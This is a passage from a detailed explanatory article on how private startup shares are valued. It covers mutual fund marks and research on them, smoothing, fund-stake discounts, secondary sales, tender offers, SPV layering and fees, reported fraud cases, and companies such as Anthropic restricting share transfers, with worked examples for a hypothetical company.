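Managers also look for evidence outside their model. According to Fortune (2017), mutual funds used prices from later rounds, secondary sales and companies' own tender offers, along with the company's results and the valuations of its peers. The IPEV guidelines give little weight to an offer that nobody has accepted. A deal that closes after the measurement date can count if it reveals information that buyers could have known on that date. If a fund values a company at the end of March and learns in April that a round closed at half the old price, it would normally have to ask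 whether negotiations in March were already heading toward that lower price.

Valuing different share classes is harder. Snook and Lewis report that many venture firms have long used a single price for every class. The 2025 guidelines allow this where market participants would expect liquidation preferences not to affect the outcome. Snook and Lewis call it "a simplification and not a default", and warn that it is unlikely to work after a markdown that leaves the company worth less than the capital invested in it.

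In the example company, the trouble starts well before that point. Suppose that listed peers fall and the fund's managers cut their values for both good exits by 20%, to $9.6 billion for a listing and $1.2 billion for a sale, but leave the probabilities unchanged. In the sale, Series E still takes its $500 million. The other preferred holders would get only $7.78 a share by converting, so they take their preference of $10 a share, and common holders get $6.67 a share.

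| | At the round | After exits fall 20% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series E share | $50.00 | $44.00 | −12% |
| Earlier preferred share | $34.44 | $28.00 | −19% |
| Common share or option | $34.44 | $26.67 | −23% |
| Whole company | $3.6bn | $2.88bn | −20% |

A fund that valued every share class at $50 and then cut them all by 20%, to $40, would now value Series E too low and the earlier preferred shares 43% too high.

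In March 2026 the board reminded funds that marks have to keep up with conditions. IPEV (2026) mentioned that lower growth expectations and AI's effect on software companies' business were putting pressure on those companies' values. The reminder has no legal force because the board only advises.

### Finding a mark in a fund's filings

American mutual funds must publicly disclose how they value their private holdings, while venture funds report their valuations only to their own investors. The mutual funds' disclosures are therefore the best public record of how institutions value private companies between funding rounds.

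The filings are free on EDGAR, the SEC's online database. A fund's latest Form N-PORT lists every holding, and the public version normally appears about two months after the end of the fund's quarter. Companies are listed under their legal names, which may differ from their brands. Dividing the reported value by the number of shares gives the fund's mark. If a fund lists 200,000 shares of the example company at $8.8 million, its mark is $44 a share. The annual and semi-annual reports, filed on Form N-CSR, usually include a note on restricted securities with the date and cost of each purchase.

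Three details can distort a comparison of funds' marks. Funds often name the company but not the share series, so it helps to match the purchase cost to the price of a known round. Funds also have different quarter-ends, and a January mark may differ from a March one for good reason. A stock split between two filings changes the price per share but not the company's value. Dechert's *SEC Acts On N-PORT And Names Rule; Staff Issues FAQs* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the SEC proposed changes to the form intended to reduce the burden on funds, so its layout and timing may change.

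These marks reflect some inside knowledge. Ng points out in *Using mutual fund marks in private market investing* that a fund that invests directly in a round typically receives quarterly accounts and board presentations. Ng ran data at Forge, a marketplace for private shares that sells a collection of such marks, so he had a commercial reason to emphasize their usefulness. Research on how funds set the marks is less favorable.

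### Different marks for the same share

The main study is *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* (Agarwal, Barber and colleagues, 2023). The figures cited here come from the 2021 working paper, which collected the values that 235 mutual funds reported for 334 securities of 199 private companies between 2010 and 2018. The funds belonged to 43 families, a family being all the funds of one manager, such as Fidelity. The hard part was working out which series each fund held, because a Series D share and a Series E share of the same company should differ in value. With the series identified, the researchers could compare the values that different funds reported for the same security on the same date.

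Their measure of disagreement is the standard deviation of the marks divided by their average. If one fund reports $19 and another $22, the measure is 10.3%. Across fund families it averaged 9.6%, but it was below 5.3% in half of the cases and above 24.8% in a tenth of them. Within a family it averaged 0.1%, because most families have one committee that sets a price for all their funds.

Mutual funds holding the same Airbnb shares sometimes agreed on their value and sometimes didn't. Fidelity Contrafund, Morgan Stanley Multicap Growth and Thrivent Growth Stock all appear to have bought Series D shares in April 2014 at $40.71, and all three still reported that price in June. By December, Morgan Stanley had raised its mark to $50.41, while the other two had not changed theirs. All three raised their marks sharply in mid-2015, shortly after Airbnb announced its Series E round, but the marks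 then diverged for a year. In September 2016, when Airbnb sold Series F shares, all three funds reported $105.

Marks for most companies were similarly jerky. On average, a fund family left its value for a private share unchanged in 46% of quarters, compared with 0.4% for its listed shares. Families took an average of 2.3 quarters to change a share's value from its purchase price. An earlier draft, *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds* (2019), put the average time between changes at 2.5 quarters.

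Funds' marks changed mainly when companies raised new rounds. The sample contains 96 follow-on rounds, in which the share price rose by 47% on average, and only six were down rounds. A year before a round, 89% of the marks on the company's existing shares were below the price that new investors would pay, typically by about a third. In the quarter of the round, the share of marks that differed from the latest price fell from 90% to 40%. Funds immediately marked about 60% of the earlier series at the new series' price, although the new shares normally carried better rights. For the newly issued shares, 86% of marks equalled the price paid, and most of the others were 10% below it, probably to allow for the difficulty of selling.

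These jumps affect fund returns. If a mutual fund has 0.5% of its assets in a private company and doubles the mark, its NAV rises by 0.5% that day. Agarwal and colleagues dated each round by the day the company filed its new certificate of incorporation, then measured how the funds holding its shares performed relative to the return expected from market movements. Over ten days the funds gained an extra 0.40% on average. Anyone who knew about the round could have bought the fund before the markup and taken part of the gain from its existing investors. The 2019 draft found little sign that people did this. The jump was smaller at large fund families and at those that had taken a big part of a round, which is consistent with better-informed funds updating earlier.

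### Do funds choose convenient moments?

Mutual fund managers have a reason to time their markups. New money tends to go to funds near the top of the annual rankings, and managers have some control over when a gain on a private share appears. The 2019 draft reported that funds near the top of the rankings raised their private marks more than lower-ranked funds did around year-end funding rounds. Another draft from that year, *Private Company Valuations by Mutual Funds*, describes how a fund family could save a markup and use it when it helped.

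The published version tests this idea, which it calls strategic NAV management, and finds no support for it. It also rejects a second explanation, that funds update because they fear lawsuits. The evidence instead favors an explanation based on funds' information. Families with larger private holdings or better access to companies update more often when there is no public news, and their marks move less in step with those of other families. The later result deserves more weight, but the change between drafts suggests that the answer depends on the test's design. Agarwal and colleagues cite an opposing view from Cederburg and Stoughton (2018), who argue that funds mark private shares up more when the fund itself is doing well.

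A late markdown can hurt a fund's investors even if the delay is honest. The largest holding of the Firsthand Technology Value Fund, nearly a tenth of its assets, was the solar company SoloPower, which the fund valued at more than four times what it had paid. In December 2010 SoloPower raised money at the same share price as in its previous round, and the fund cut its mark by more than 70%. That cut would take roughly 7% off NAV. Investors who had redeemed the week before escaped the loss and left more of it to those who stayed. The following year the fund became a closed-end fund and stopped offering redemptions.

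That incentive to leave first may be strongest in a bad market. Agarwal and colleagues found that investors pulled money out of poorly performing funds faster if the funds held a lot of private shares and venture returns were negative. Their sample ends in 2018 and contains hardly any down rounds, so it provides little evidence of how fast funds mark down their shares when many companies lose value together.

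### Junior shares at senior prices

Because funds tend to move every series to the newest price, the same researchers and Harshini Shanker studied junior shares in *Do Investors Overvalue Startups?*, the paper mentioned earlier. The funds valued old and new shares almost alike, so they carried the junior shares they had bought directly from companies at an average of 43.3% above model value.

An earlier preferred share in the example company has a model value of $34.44. A fund that marks it at the Series E price of $50 values it 45% above that.

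Some funds held two series of one company and reported the same price for both. The researchers calculated what the company would be worth if each mark were right, and the two values differed by 37% on average. The example company has a similar gap. A Series E share is worth $50 if the company is worth $3.6 billion. With the same odds and the same eight-to-one exits, an earlier preferred share is worth $50 only if the company is worth about $5.1 billion, so a $50 mark can't be right for both.

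The prospect of an IPO, after which every share is worth the same, seems to explain only part of the gap between funds' marks on junior shares and model value. Within five years of a mutual fund's first investment, 45% of the companies went public, against 14% for ordinary Series C investments by venture funds, but about 40% were still private. Funds also marked junior shares closer to model value when an IPO was less than twelve months away, the opposite of what we would expect if upcoming listings explained the gap. The gap also narrowed after down rounds. The researchers conclude that funds neglect bad outcomes until one occurs, and that inexperience plays a part, because fund families with a longer history in startups deviated less from model value.

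Sialm, who doubted the model's assumptions, was also puzzled by the shares that funds had bought in secondary sales. In the version of the paper he discussed, funds valued these shares at 138.9% above the model's value. The funds had paid close to those prices, so careless marking alone wouldn't explain the gap, and the buyers would have had to be very naive. He asked who the sellers were, and whether some belonged to the same financial group as the funds or did the fund family favors in return. He also wanted data from after 2018, to include a bust as well as a boom, and evidence on whether funds with many junior shares later performed worse.

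The secondary purchases also make it harder to call the shares "overvalued", because fair value is a selling price. If other funds would have paid $50 for an earlier preferred share of the example company, a mark of $50 met the accounting definition, even if the share was a bad buy at that price. The study shows that marks on junior shares exceed what their rights are worth under a reasonable model, but it can't show that the funds broke the rules. The size of the gap is uncertain for any one company. With a middle exit of $3 billion instead of $1.5 billion, an earlier preferred share in the example is worth $41.11, and a mark of $50 is only 22% too high.

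When reading a filing, it helps to check which series the fund holds. If the fund holds an old series and marks it at the newest round's price, the mark adds almost no information beyond the funding announcement.

### Smoothing

Slow updating has a regular effect on reported values, which a simple formula captures. Let V be what a holding is worth now, M the fund's mark, and a the part of the remaining gap that the fund closes each quarter:

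new M = old M + a × (V − old M)

Suppose a holding worth $100 falls to $70 in one quarter and stays there. If the fund recognizes 40% of the unreported loss each quarter (a = 40%), it reports losses of $12 in the first quarter, $7.20 in the second and about $4.30 in the third.

| Quarter | Actual value | Mark | Loss reported, as part of the original $100 | Actual value ÷ mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
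| Before | $100 | $100.00 | – | 100% |
| 1 | $70 | $88.00 | 12.0% | 80% |
| 2 | $70 | $80.80 | 7.2% | 87% |
| 3 | $70 | $76.48 | 4.3% | 92% |
| 4 | $70 | $73.89 | 2.6% | 95% |

This can happen without any fund shading its marks on purpose. If many funds hold the share, and each has a 40% chance per quarter of correcting its mark in full, the average mark follows the same path. The 2.3 quarters that fund families took to move off the purchase price correspond to a chance of about 43% a quarter, so 40% is a plausible figure for illustration. Many of those first moves were probably partial, though.

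Smoothing makes private holdings look safer than they are. If the true changes in value are independent from one quarter to the next, the reported changes have a standard deviation of √(a ÷ (2 − a)) times the true one, which is half when a is 40%. A fund can then show half the volatility of listed shares while owning companies that are just as risky. Stale marks are one reason it is hard to measure how strongly private equity moves with the stock market. The published estimates that Korteweg collected range from less than 1% to more than 2.5% for each 1% move in the market.

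The formula can also be used to estimate the current value from reported marks, by dividing the reported change by a and adding the result to the old mark. If a is 0.4 and the mark falls from $100 to $88, the change of −$12 divided by 0.4 is −$30, which gives a current value of $70. The estimate is only as accurate as the guess about a, and the method works better for a fund's whole portfolio than for a single company, whose mark tends to stay the same for a while and then change sharply.

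### The markdowns of 2022 and 2023

When mutual funds marked down startups in late 2015 and the press noticed, founders debated whether to keep such funds out of their next funding rounds, according to a 2017 Fortune article. Companies stay private partly to avoid showing a bad quarter publicly, and a public markdown takes that advantage away.

Markdowns were much more widespread after the 2021 boom. More than half the mutual fund marks that Ng tracked were below the last round's price, and about 65% of the unicorns had been marked down. Ng's explanation was that unicorns had raised so much at the peak that they didn't need to raise again, so funds were comparing their current value with an old peak price. Smaller companies had raised money since then, at prices closer to current conditions.

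Stripe, the payments company, is the best-known case. It raised $600 million in March 2021 at a headline valuation of $95 billion. Its next round, in March 2023, raised more than $6.5 billion at $50 billion, 47% lower. A fund that waited for a new round before changing its mark would have reported no loss for two years, then almost the whole loss in one quarter. The wait would have been hard to justify, because the Nasdaq index lost about a third of its value during 2022. Any fund that had calibrated its mark to listed technology companies had reason to cut it long before the 2023 round.

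Stripe then recovered. A tender offer in February 2024 valued it at $65 billion, and another a year later at $91.5 billion. When prices rise, marks that are slow to change are too low. A fund still using the $50 billion figure just before the 2024 tender valued Stripe 23% below the tender valuation. These valuations include both new and existing shares, and the number of shares changed over the period, so the price per share didn't move in quite the same proportions. Still, Stripe's recovery is a reason not to treat a markdown as a forecast. The funds that cut Stripe in 2022 were estimating what a sale would fetch at the time, and the 2023 round showed they were right about the direction. Neither they nor the new investors could know that most of the loss would reverse within two years.

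### Venture funds' own marks

Venture fund investors can't redeem at NAV, so a wrong mark doesn't shift money between them as it does in a mutual fund. It usually doesn't raise the manager's fee either. Korteweg puts the typical fee at 2% a year of the money investors have committed, often changing later to 2% of the cost of unsold investments.

The mark matters when the manager raises the next fund. Most cash comes back to investors between the fourth and ninth years, so a firm that starts raising money before then has mainly unsold holdings to show, and its past performance is largely its own estimate. Agarwal and colleagues summarise three studies of venture and buyout funds (Jenkinson, Sousa and Stucke, 2013; Barber and Yasuda, 2017; Brown, Gredil and Kaplan, 2019) as finding that some managers, for instance those with little reputation, manage their NAVs during fundraising.

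Brown and his co-authors also found that underperforming managers who inflated their returns were unlikely to raise another fund, which suggests that investors recognized the inflation. The best managers probably undervalued their holdings. A high mark from an unproven firm that is raising money therefore deserves more suspicion than the same mark from an established firm that has just finished.

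### What buyers pay for a stake in a fund

Pension funds and other investors who want to leave a venture fund early can sell their stake to someone else, and the price shows how an outside buyer values the stake compared with the fund's marks. Jefferies' *Global Secondary Market Review* (2026) puts the average price of fund stakes in the first half of 2026 at 87% of net asset value (NAV). Stakes in buyout funds, which buy whole companies with borrowed money, sold at 91%, and those in venture funds at 79%.

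| Price as % of NAV | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All funds | 86 | 92 | 81 | 85 | 89 | 87 | 87 |
| Venture funds | 75 | 88 | 68 | 68 | 75 | 78 | 79 |

Campbell Lutyens' *Secondary Market Overview Report* (2026) gives a similar overall figure, an average discount of 13.3% for the same half-year, but a different one for venture. The advisory firm, which surveys more than 120 buyers, reports that the venture discount widened from 26% to 32%, while Jefferies, which draws on its own deals and public ones, reports that it narrowed to 21%. The figures most likely differ because each firm counts a different mix of deals. Jefferies describes a divided market in which buyers pay high prices for funds that hold leading AI companies and demand steep discounts on software-heavy ones, so a few large portfolios can move the average a long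 way. A typical venture stake probably sold for between two thirds and four fifths of NAV.

Fund stakes can sell below NAV even when the marks are right, so a 21% discount doesn't prove that the marks are 21% too high. Suppose the marks are exactly right, the companies will grow in value by 10% a year, and the fund will pay out after four years. A buyer who wants to earn 15% a year while waiting will offer (1.10 ÷ 1.15)⁴, or 84% of NAV. Jefferies also found that 45% of the sellers were trying to raise cash, and people who need cash accept lower prices.

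When values fall, out-of-date marks make the discount look larger. In the smoothing example, the holding's actual value was 80% of its mark one quarter after the fall, so a buyer who paid what it was worth would have seemed to get a 20% discount. Out-of-date marks probably contributed to the drop in venture prices from 88% of NAV in 2021 to 68% in 2022. But in the example the gap has almost closed after a year, while real venture prices were no higher relative to NAV in 2023. Either values kept falling, or funds corrected their marks by less than 40% of the gap each quarter, or buyers wanted a higher return for waiting. The average prices alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

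In early 2026, funds less than five years old sold at single-digit discounts to NAV, while funds over ten years old sold at discounts of 25% or more. Jefferies attributes the larger discounts to companies that buyers regard as troubled and hard to sell. Quoted prices can also overstate what the seller receives, since in 26% of sales the buyer paid part of the money later. A price of 80% of NAV, with half due after a year, is worth about 76% today at an interest rate of 10%.

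### Gains on the day of purchase

Many buyers of these stakes are evergreen funds, which have no end date, take in new money continuously and limit withdrawals. When such a fund buys a stake in another fund, American accounting rules let it carry the stake at the NAV that the other fund reports. This shortcut, called the "practical expedient", means the buyer doesn't have to value every company in the portfolio itself.

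A fund that pays $79 for a venture fund stake with a NAV of $100 can record the stake at $100 and immediately report a 27% gain, even though nothing has happened at the companies. The calibration rule for direct holdings would produce no gain, because the price paid in an orderly sale is fair value on that day.

The effect grows with the inflow of new money. If an evergreen fund with $100 million in assets receives $20 million and spends it on stakes at 80% of NAV, those stakes have a reported NAV of $25 million. The fund books a $5 million gain, a 4.2% return for the quarter on $120 million. To repeat that return next quarter, it has to attract and spend proportionately more. This source of return ends when the inflows stop. Investors who join after the write-up pay $100 for what the fund had just bought for $80.

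Financial Investigator's *EDHEC* (2026) reports on a study of evergreen funds registered with the SEC by EDHEC Infra & Private Assets, a research group. More than 70% of the funds' gains since 2021 were unrealised, meaning they existed only as marks. For newer funds the figure could exceed 90%. The researchers say that quick markups on secondary purchases often inflate reported returns, and that they make the funds look steadier than they are.

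A milder view, in an article in Delano, is that the discount may be a genuine bargain, and that if the underlying companies are eventually sold at their marks, the gain was real but recorded early. That is possible, but it assumes that the marks are right, and a seller who accepted a 21% discount preferred the cash. The early gain also does not measure how well the companies are doing, so it is a poor guide to later returns.

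An investor can check whether a fund's return came mainly from buying stakes at a discount. The fund's accounts separate realised from unrealised gains, and the list of holdings usually shows each stake's cost next to its value. If stakes bought in the past few months are already valued 20% or 30% above cost, most of the reported return probably came from the purchase discount.

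## How a secondary sale works and what its price implies for the company

A secondary sale of shares puts a price on one company, whereas the price of a fund stake reflects dozens of companies. To judge the implied valuation that news reports calculate from a share sale, a reader needs to know which class of share was sold and how much of the buyer's money reached the seller.

### One sale from start to finish

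Suppose an engineer at the example company owns 50,000 common shares and wants to sell shares to buy a house. Series E investors paid $50 a share a few weeks ago. The engineer first has to find a buyer, through a broker or a platform such as Hiive or Forge. Many expressions of interest lead nowhere. BNN Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO leaves some private share buyers unsure what they own* (2026) describes a broker who was looking for $1.2 billion of SpaceX stock for an Emirati sheikh. The sheikh could not buy shares directly, and the deal never closed. Offers to sell can be duplicates. *Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that different brokers repeatedly offer the same blocks of shares, so five offers may come from one seller.

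The two sides then negotiate, often starting from the last round's price. The buyer may never see the company's accounts, and the seller may be in a hurry. *Situational Awareness sold its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount* (Dina, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account of one such sale, in which the investment firm Situational Awareness auctioned its stake in Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, with a 12-hour deadline. The deadline probably explains part of the discount. The engineer has more time and agrees on $40 a share, or $2 million in all.

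Next, the board has to approve the transfer of the common shares. Limits on preferred shares vary but become much more common once a company is worth $10 billion or more, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales*.

The company or its investors may also use their right of first refusal to buy the shares at $40. Some investors hold co-sale rights, which let them sell part of their own stake in the same deal, so the engineer may sell fewer than 50,000 shares. The first-refusal period can last 90 days or longer. Zheng and Wilkins reproduce figures from Forge that put the average rate of first refusals since 2019 at 17.7%, with at least one quarter as low as 6.7%. Companies and investors have the most reason to use the right when the price is low, so the sales that outsiders complete probably tend to have higher prices.

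At settlement the buyer pays, and the company or its transfer agent (the firm that keeps the share register) replaces the engineer's name with the buyer's. The buyer becomes a shareholder only at that point. The $40 price may be several months old by then, and a database that lists the sale under its closing date makes the price look more recent than it is.

### Tender offers

A tender offer puts all these steps on one timetable. The company, or an investor working with it, sets a price, decides who may sell and how much, and gives holders a few weeks to accept. Either the company buys the shares with its own cash or outside investors buy them. *Secondary transactions*, a guide by the accounting firm PwC, reports that close to 60% of eligible holders take part on average. Three companies, OpenAI ($6.6 billion), Anthropic ($5.5 billion) and SpaceX ($2.6 billion), accounted for more than nine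 tenths of the value of the twelve offers that Zheng and Wilkins counted.

Hundreds of people may sell at the tender price, but none of them bargained over it, and the company may have its own reasons for choosing it, such as rewarding staff. PwC explains that if the company or an existing investor pays employees more than fair value for their shares, the company generally has to record the excess as pay, unless the payment clearly had another purpose. If accountants put the fair value of a common share in the example company at $34.44 and the company bought shares at $40, the extra $5.56 per share would normally count as pay.

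A high price also has a drawback, because it can raise the next 409A appraisal. In the earlier example, a common share was appraised at $27.55, and a sale at $40 is 45% above that. An appraiser who gave the sale half the weight would raise the appraisal to $33.78, and new employees would get options with an exercise price 23% higher. PwC argues that real trades between independent parties are usually better evidence of fair value than a model's inputs. It disagrees with some companies and appraisers that have given secondary sales little weight, often on the grounds that the buyers knew too little. PwC would give more weight to large, recent trades by several unrelated buyers and less to one by a buyer with a strategic motive, and outsiders can sensibly do the same.

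### What the buyer ends up owning

When a special purpose vehicle (SPV) joins a company's share register, the board approves the SPV but not the people who later buy into it. Glen Anderson, head of the brokerage Rainmaker Securities, explains in *As SpaceX goes public, a $100 billion shadow market faces a reckoning* (Garfinkle, 2026) that SPV members trade units, not shares, so the register does not change. An SPV can also buy into another SPV, creating several layers. In a forward contract, the buyer pays now and the seller promises to deliver the shares later, usually after an IPO.

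| Channel | What the buyer owns | Company's consent | Whom the buyer can hold to the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | Shares in the buyer's own name | Usually required | The company, which owes the buyer the rights of that share class |
| Tender offer | Shares in the buyer's own name, unless the company itself is the buyer | Built into the offer | The company |
| Single-layer SPV | A stake in an entity that owns the shares | Required for the SPV, not for its members | The SPV's manager |
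| Multilayer SPV | A stake in an entity that owns a stake in another | Required only for the first layer | The manager of the nearest layer |
| Forward contract | A promise of shares | Often not sought, though the company may forbid the contract | The seller, if the contract is valid |

A member of a second-layer SPV who suspects that the shares don't exist has no right to ask the company whether they do. A Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg reports that investors can often see only the entity directly above them. Peter Wright, a middleman, told Reuters that his firm refuses any deal with more than one intermediary because nobody can check the ownership.

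SPVs also benefit companies. An American company may have to publish regular accounts, as a listed company does, if it has 2,000 or more holders of record, or 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests for experienced or wealthy investors. Stanford, Zheng and Wilkins (2026) note in *When Access to VC Becomes a Liability* that SPVs help companies stay below these limits. Hundreds of people can invest through one SPV, which appears on the register as a single holder.

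### How large the market is

PitchBook's estimate of $121.7 billion for the year to June 2026 includes about $14.6 billion of deals led by fund managers, who typically move a holding from an old fund into a new one that they also run. The other $107.1 billion is direct sales of company shares, and only $29.7 billion of that comes from reported trades.

To estimate the reported part, Zheng and Wilkins added up tender offers and subtracted a quarter for double counting, which gave $19.1 billion. They then added the trades that platforms and brokers disclosed. They also added the volume reported by two data providers, but counted only half of it because some of those trades would appear twice.

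They calculated the rest by estimating how much of each of the 65 most actively traded American unicorns belonged to the investors from each funding round. They then assumed those investors had a 30% chance of selling stakes more than ten years old, a 15% chance of selling stakes five to ten years old, and a 1% chance of selling newer stakes or those from Series D or later. This produced an estimate of $94.2 billion in untracked sales, or $60.6 billion without OpenAI and Anthropic. Adding the reported trades gives a range of $90.3 billion to $123.9 billion, with a midpoint of $107.1 billion.

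The range reflects only whether those two companies are included in the calculation. It doesn't account for uncertainty in the percentages, which matter more. If holders sold at half the assumed rate, the midpoint would fall to about $68 billion. The market's growth is easier to believe than its size, because PitchBook has published a comparable estimate each quarter.

Nobody has reliable figures for how much of the whole market goes through each channel. On Caplight, one of the two data providers, single-layer SPVs overtook direct transfers by value in 2026. Caplight also tracks multilayer SPVs and forward contracts, but the deals that are hardest to trace are probably the least likely to reach any database.

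### Companies tighten control

As SPVs spread, the most sought-after companies began to publicise rules that had mostly appeared only in their bylaws. OpenAI declared that any transfer of its equity without its written consent was void. According to Stanford and colleagues, it did so after Robinhood launched tokens in Europe that were linked to OpenAI and backed by a stake in an SPV. The defense technology company Anduril warned that any offer to invest that did not come from or through the company was "very likely a scam".

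Anthropic went furthest, updating its February 2026 warning about stock scams on May 12 to name eight firms as unauthorized (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Warns Investors to Avoid Certain Secondary Markets*, 2026). In the post, the company says that any transfer of its stock, or of any interest in it, is void without board approval (Anthropic, 2026). It also bars SPVs from acquiring shares and warns that forward contracts and tokens may have no value.

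Quartz (2026) lists the eight firms: Open Door Partners, Unicorns Exchange, Pachamama, Lionheart Ventures, Hiive, Forge Global, Sydecar and Upmarket. Several objected. Forge and Hiive said they handle only transfers the issuer has approved. Sydecar, which administers SPVs, said its role is administrative and that the people who set up each deal must confirm they have the necessary consents. Unicorns Exchange said it is a matchmaker, not a broker.

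The word "void" alarmed people who had bought through special purpose vehicles (SPVs). OnlyCFO, a newsletter on company finance, explains that a voidable contract stands until one side cancels it, while a void transfer never legally happened, so the buyer owns no shares even if the paperwork says otherwise. The newsletter also quotes a standard clause in employee option plans that forbids transferring even the economic benefit of the shares. If an employee bound by such a clause signs a forward contract, the buyer might be unable to enforce it.

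The warning had less effect than its wording suggested. By mid-July Anthropic had removed seven of the eight firms from the warning, leaving only Unicorns Exchange, though it said removal did not mean approval. In May the warning had said that third parties selling to the public were likely either committing fraud or offering something that may have no value, but Anthropic later dropped the reference to fraud. SPVs were already among Anthropic's registered owners, according to Garfinkle. Zheng and Wilkins think the company was unlikely to cancel the SPVs' holdings because the legal work would be arduous, and they expect the tighter rules to affect new SPVs. Axios reports that under Delaware law, a restriction introduced after someone acquires shares binds that shareholder only if they agree to it.

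People kept selling access to Anthropic's shares, although the bylaws may well have deterred some cautious buyers. *Anthropic Isn't Public Yet, but Access Already Comes With a Markup* (Lasmarias, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report from November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's IPO. One seller was offering more than $1 billion of existing shares through an SPV, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion, plus a fee. A brokerage, JonesTrading, was marketing up to $500 million of shares that investors expected to receive in the IPO, for 3% to 5% above the offer price.

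### Layers of fees, and fraud

Each layer of an SPV normally has a manager who charges fees. BNN Bloomberg reports that shares can pass through as many as five intermediaries. An investor told Garfinkle about stacks of more than four layers with combined fees of 20% upfront, 2% a year, and over 30% of any profit. Over five years, the upfront and annual fees alone total 30% of the investment. If they all come out of the money invested, $100 buys $70 worth of shares, which must rise 43% for the investor to break even.

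Layers of SPVs also delay the transfer of shares to investors. According to AI Directory, which summarises a TechCrunch report, the first SPV has 30 days to pass on shares after an IPO lock-up ends, and one fund manager estimated that investors in the bottom layer might wait eight or nine months. Their stake can lose much of its value before they can sell it.

Some secondary prices have been fraudulent. Giovanni Pennetta, who had sold nonexistent Anduril shares, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in March 2026. In a $65 million case, three men pleaded guilty in December 2025 to a fraud that included hidden markups, which Stanford and colleagues report at times exceeded 95% of the investment's value. If an SPV added 95% to the engineer's $40, its members would pay $78 a share. Multiplying that by the share count would value the company at $7.8 billion, although the seller's price implied $4.0 billion.

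Other cases are still allegations. *SEC sues Adit Ventures advisor over alleged pre-IPO fund fraud* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC complaint that a New York adviser concealed markups, misused client money and pledged fund assets as collateral. *Investor says pre-IPO fund hid markups on SpaceX, Stripe stakes* (Romero, 2026) describes a separate suit in which a Californian who had invested $3.3 million accuses a New Jersey fund of inflating his prices and cutting off his access to records. *SEC Charges Boiler Room Operator and Three Entities with Defrauding Retail Investors* (Newsfile, 2026) is the SEC's announcement of a $74 million case. According to *When pre-IPO shares are too good to be true* (Oreskovic, 2026), the SEC also accuses two partners of raising nearly $6 million for stakes in private companies and investing less than half of it in them. One partner called the allegations completely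 false.

Nobody knows how common fraud is. Stanford and colleagues regard the 2025 cases as the predictable result of high demand, little transparency and inexperienced buyers. Clara Vydyanath, who has worked in secondaries since 2018, told Garfinkle that she sees little outright fraud but a lot of misrepresentation. Misrepresentation may be the bigger problem for anyone reading prices, because a quote that looks honest but includes an undisclosed markup still enters the databases.

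### From a quote to a company value

Suppose the engineer sells directly to the buyer at $40 a share, with no intermediary's fee. On the round's own assumptions, a common share was worth $34.44, so the buyer paid 16% more than that. A typical report would instead give an implied valuation of $4.0 billion, which is $40 times the company's 100 million shares and options, and describe it as a 20% discount to the $5.0 billion headline valuation. That discount comes from comparing a common share with a Series E share, which has a $50 preference.

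To turn the price into a company value, repeat the earlier search with the same odds and the same eight-to-one exits, this time for the value at which a common share is worth $40. Call the middling sale price Y, in billions of dollars. The listing is then worth 8Y, or $80 × Y a share. In the sale, Series E holders take their $0.5 billion first and the other 90 million shares divide the rest. So

common share = 25% × 80Y + 40% × (Y − 0.5) ÷ 0.09 = 24.44Y − 2.22

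Setting this equal to $40 gives Y as about 1.73. The company's value is 25% of 8Y plus 40% of Y, or 2.4Y, which is about $4.15 billion.

| | $13.8bn listing (25%) | $1.73bn sale (40%) | Failure (35%) | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series E share | $138.18 | $50 | $0 | $54.55 |
| Common share | $138.18 | $13.64 | $0 | $40.00 |
| Whole company | $13.8bn | $1.73bn | $0 | $4.15bn |

That is 15% above the $3.6 billion that the Series E round implied. The sale is therefore evidence that the company has gained value since the round, even though newspapers would report it as a 20% discount. For the price to imply no change, the engineer would have had to sell at $34.44, which would be reported as a 31% discount.

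The assumptions about exits matter here too. If the middling exit at the time of the round was really $3 billion, the round implied a company value of $4.2 billion. With that ratio between the exits, a $40 common share implies about $4.1 billion today, a fall of 3%. The two versions differ on whether the company has gained or lost value since the round, but their estimates of its value today are within 2% of each other. A common share has no preference of its own, so its price follows the value of the whole company more closely than the price of a Series E share does.

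Calculating a company's implied valuation from a secondary price requires facts that a quote often lacks. Dividing the headline valuation by the share price in that round gives the share count, provided the stock has not split since. The share class is harder to establish because, as PwC mentions, a company sometimes agrees to exchange the shares for another class after the sale. A buyer who pays $40 for common shares that will become preferred is getting something different from a buyer of ordinary common shares. A quote on a platform may also be an asking price that no buyer has accepted. Even if a sale took place at $40, the buyer and seller each had reasons for trading that may have pushed the price up or down.

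### The same share through an SPV

Suppose an SPV buys the engineer's shares at $40 and charges its members a 5% entry fee and 20% of their profits. A member pays $42 per share. If the company lists at $12 billion, the share is worth $120 and the profit is $78. The manager takes $15.60, leaving the member with $104.40 of the $120. In the $1.5 billion sale there is no profit to share, and the member gets $11.11. On the round's assumptions, the member's stake is worth 25% of $104.40 plus 40% of $11.11, or about $30.50 per share. A second SPV that buys into the first and charges the same fees lowers the value again.

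| | Buyer pays | $12bn listing (25%) | $1.5bn sale (40%) | Worth on the round's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share bought directly | $40.00 | $120.00 | $11.11 | $34.44 |
| Through one SPV | $42.00 | $104.40 | $11.11 | $30.54 |
| Through two SPVs | $44.10 | $92.34 | $11.11 | $27.53 |

The member of the first SPV gets 73 cents of value for each dollar, and the member of the second gets 62. Some of that loss comes from the $40 price, which was above the value the round implied for a common share. But even if $40 is right and the company is worth $4.15 billion, the claim through one SPV is worth only about $35.20. These figures also assume that the shares exist and that the company recognises the SPV. A buyer who sees a one-in-ten chance that the claim is worthless should reduce these values by another tenth.

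An SPV price therefore needs its own conversion to a company value. Multiplying $42 by 100 million shares gives $4.2 billion, but this includes the manager's entry fee. Without the fee, the price is the $40 that the seller received, and the model gives a value of $4.15 billion. A member who considers $42 a fair price after accounting for the manager's share of profits must believe that the company is worth about $4.9 billion, 37% more than the Series E round implied.

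## Why secondary prices can be too high or too low

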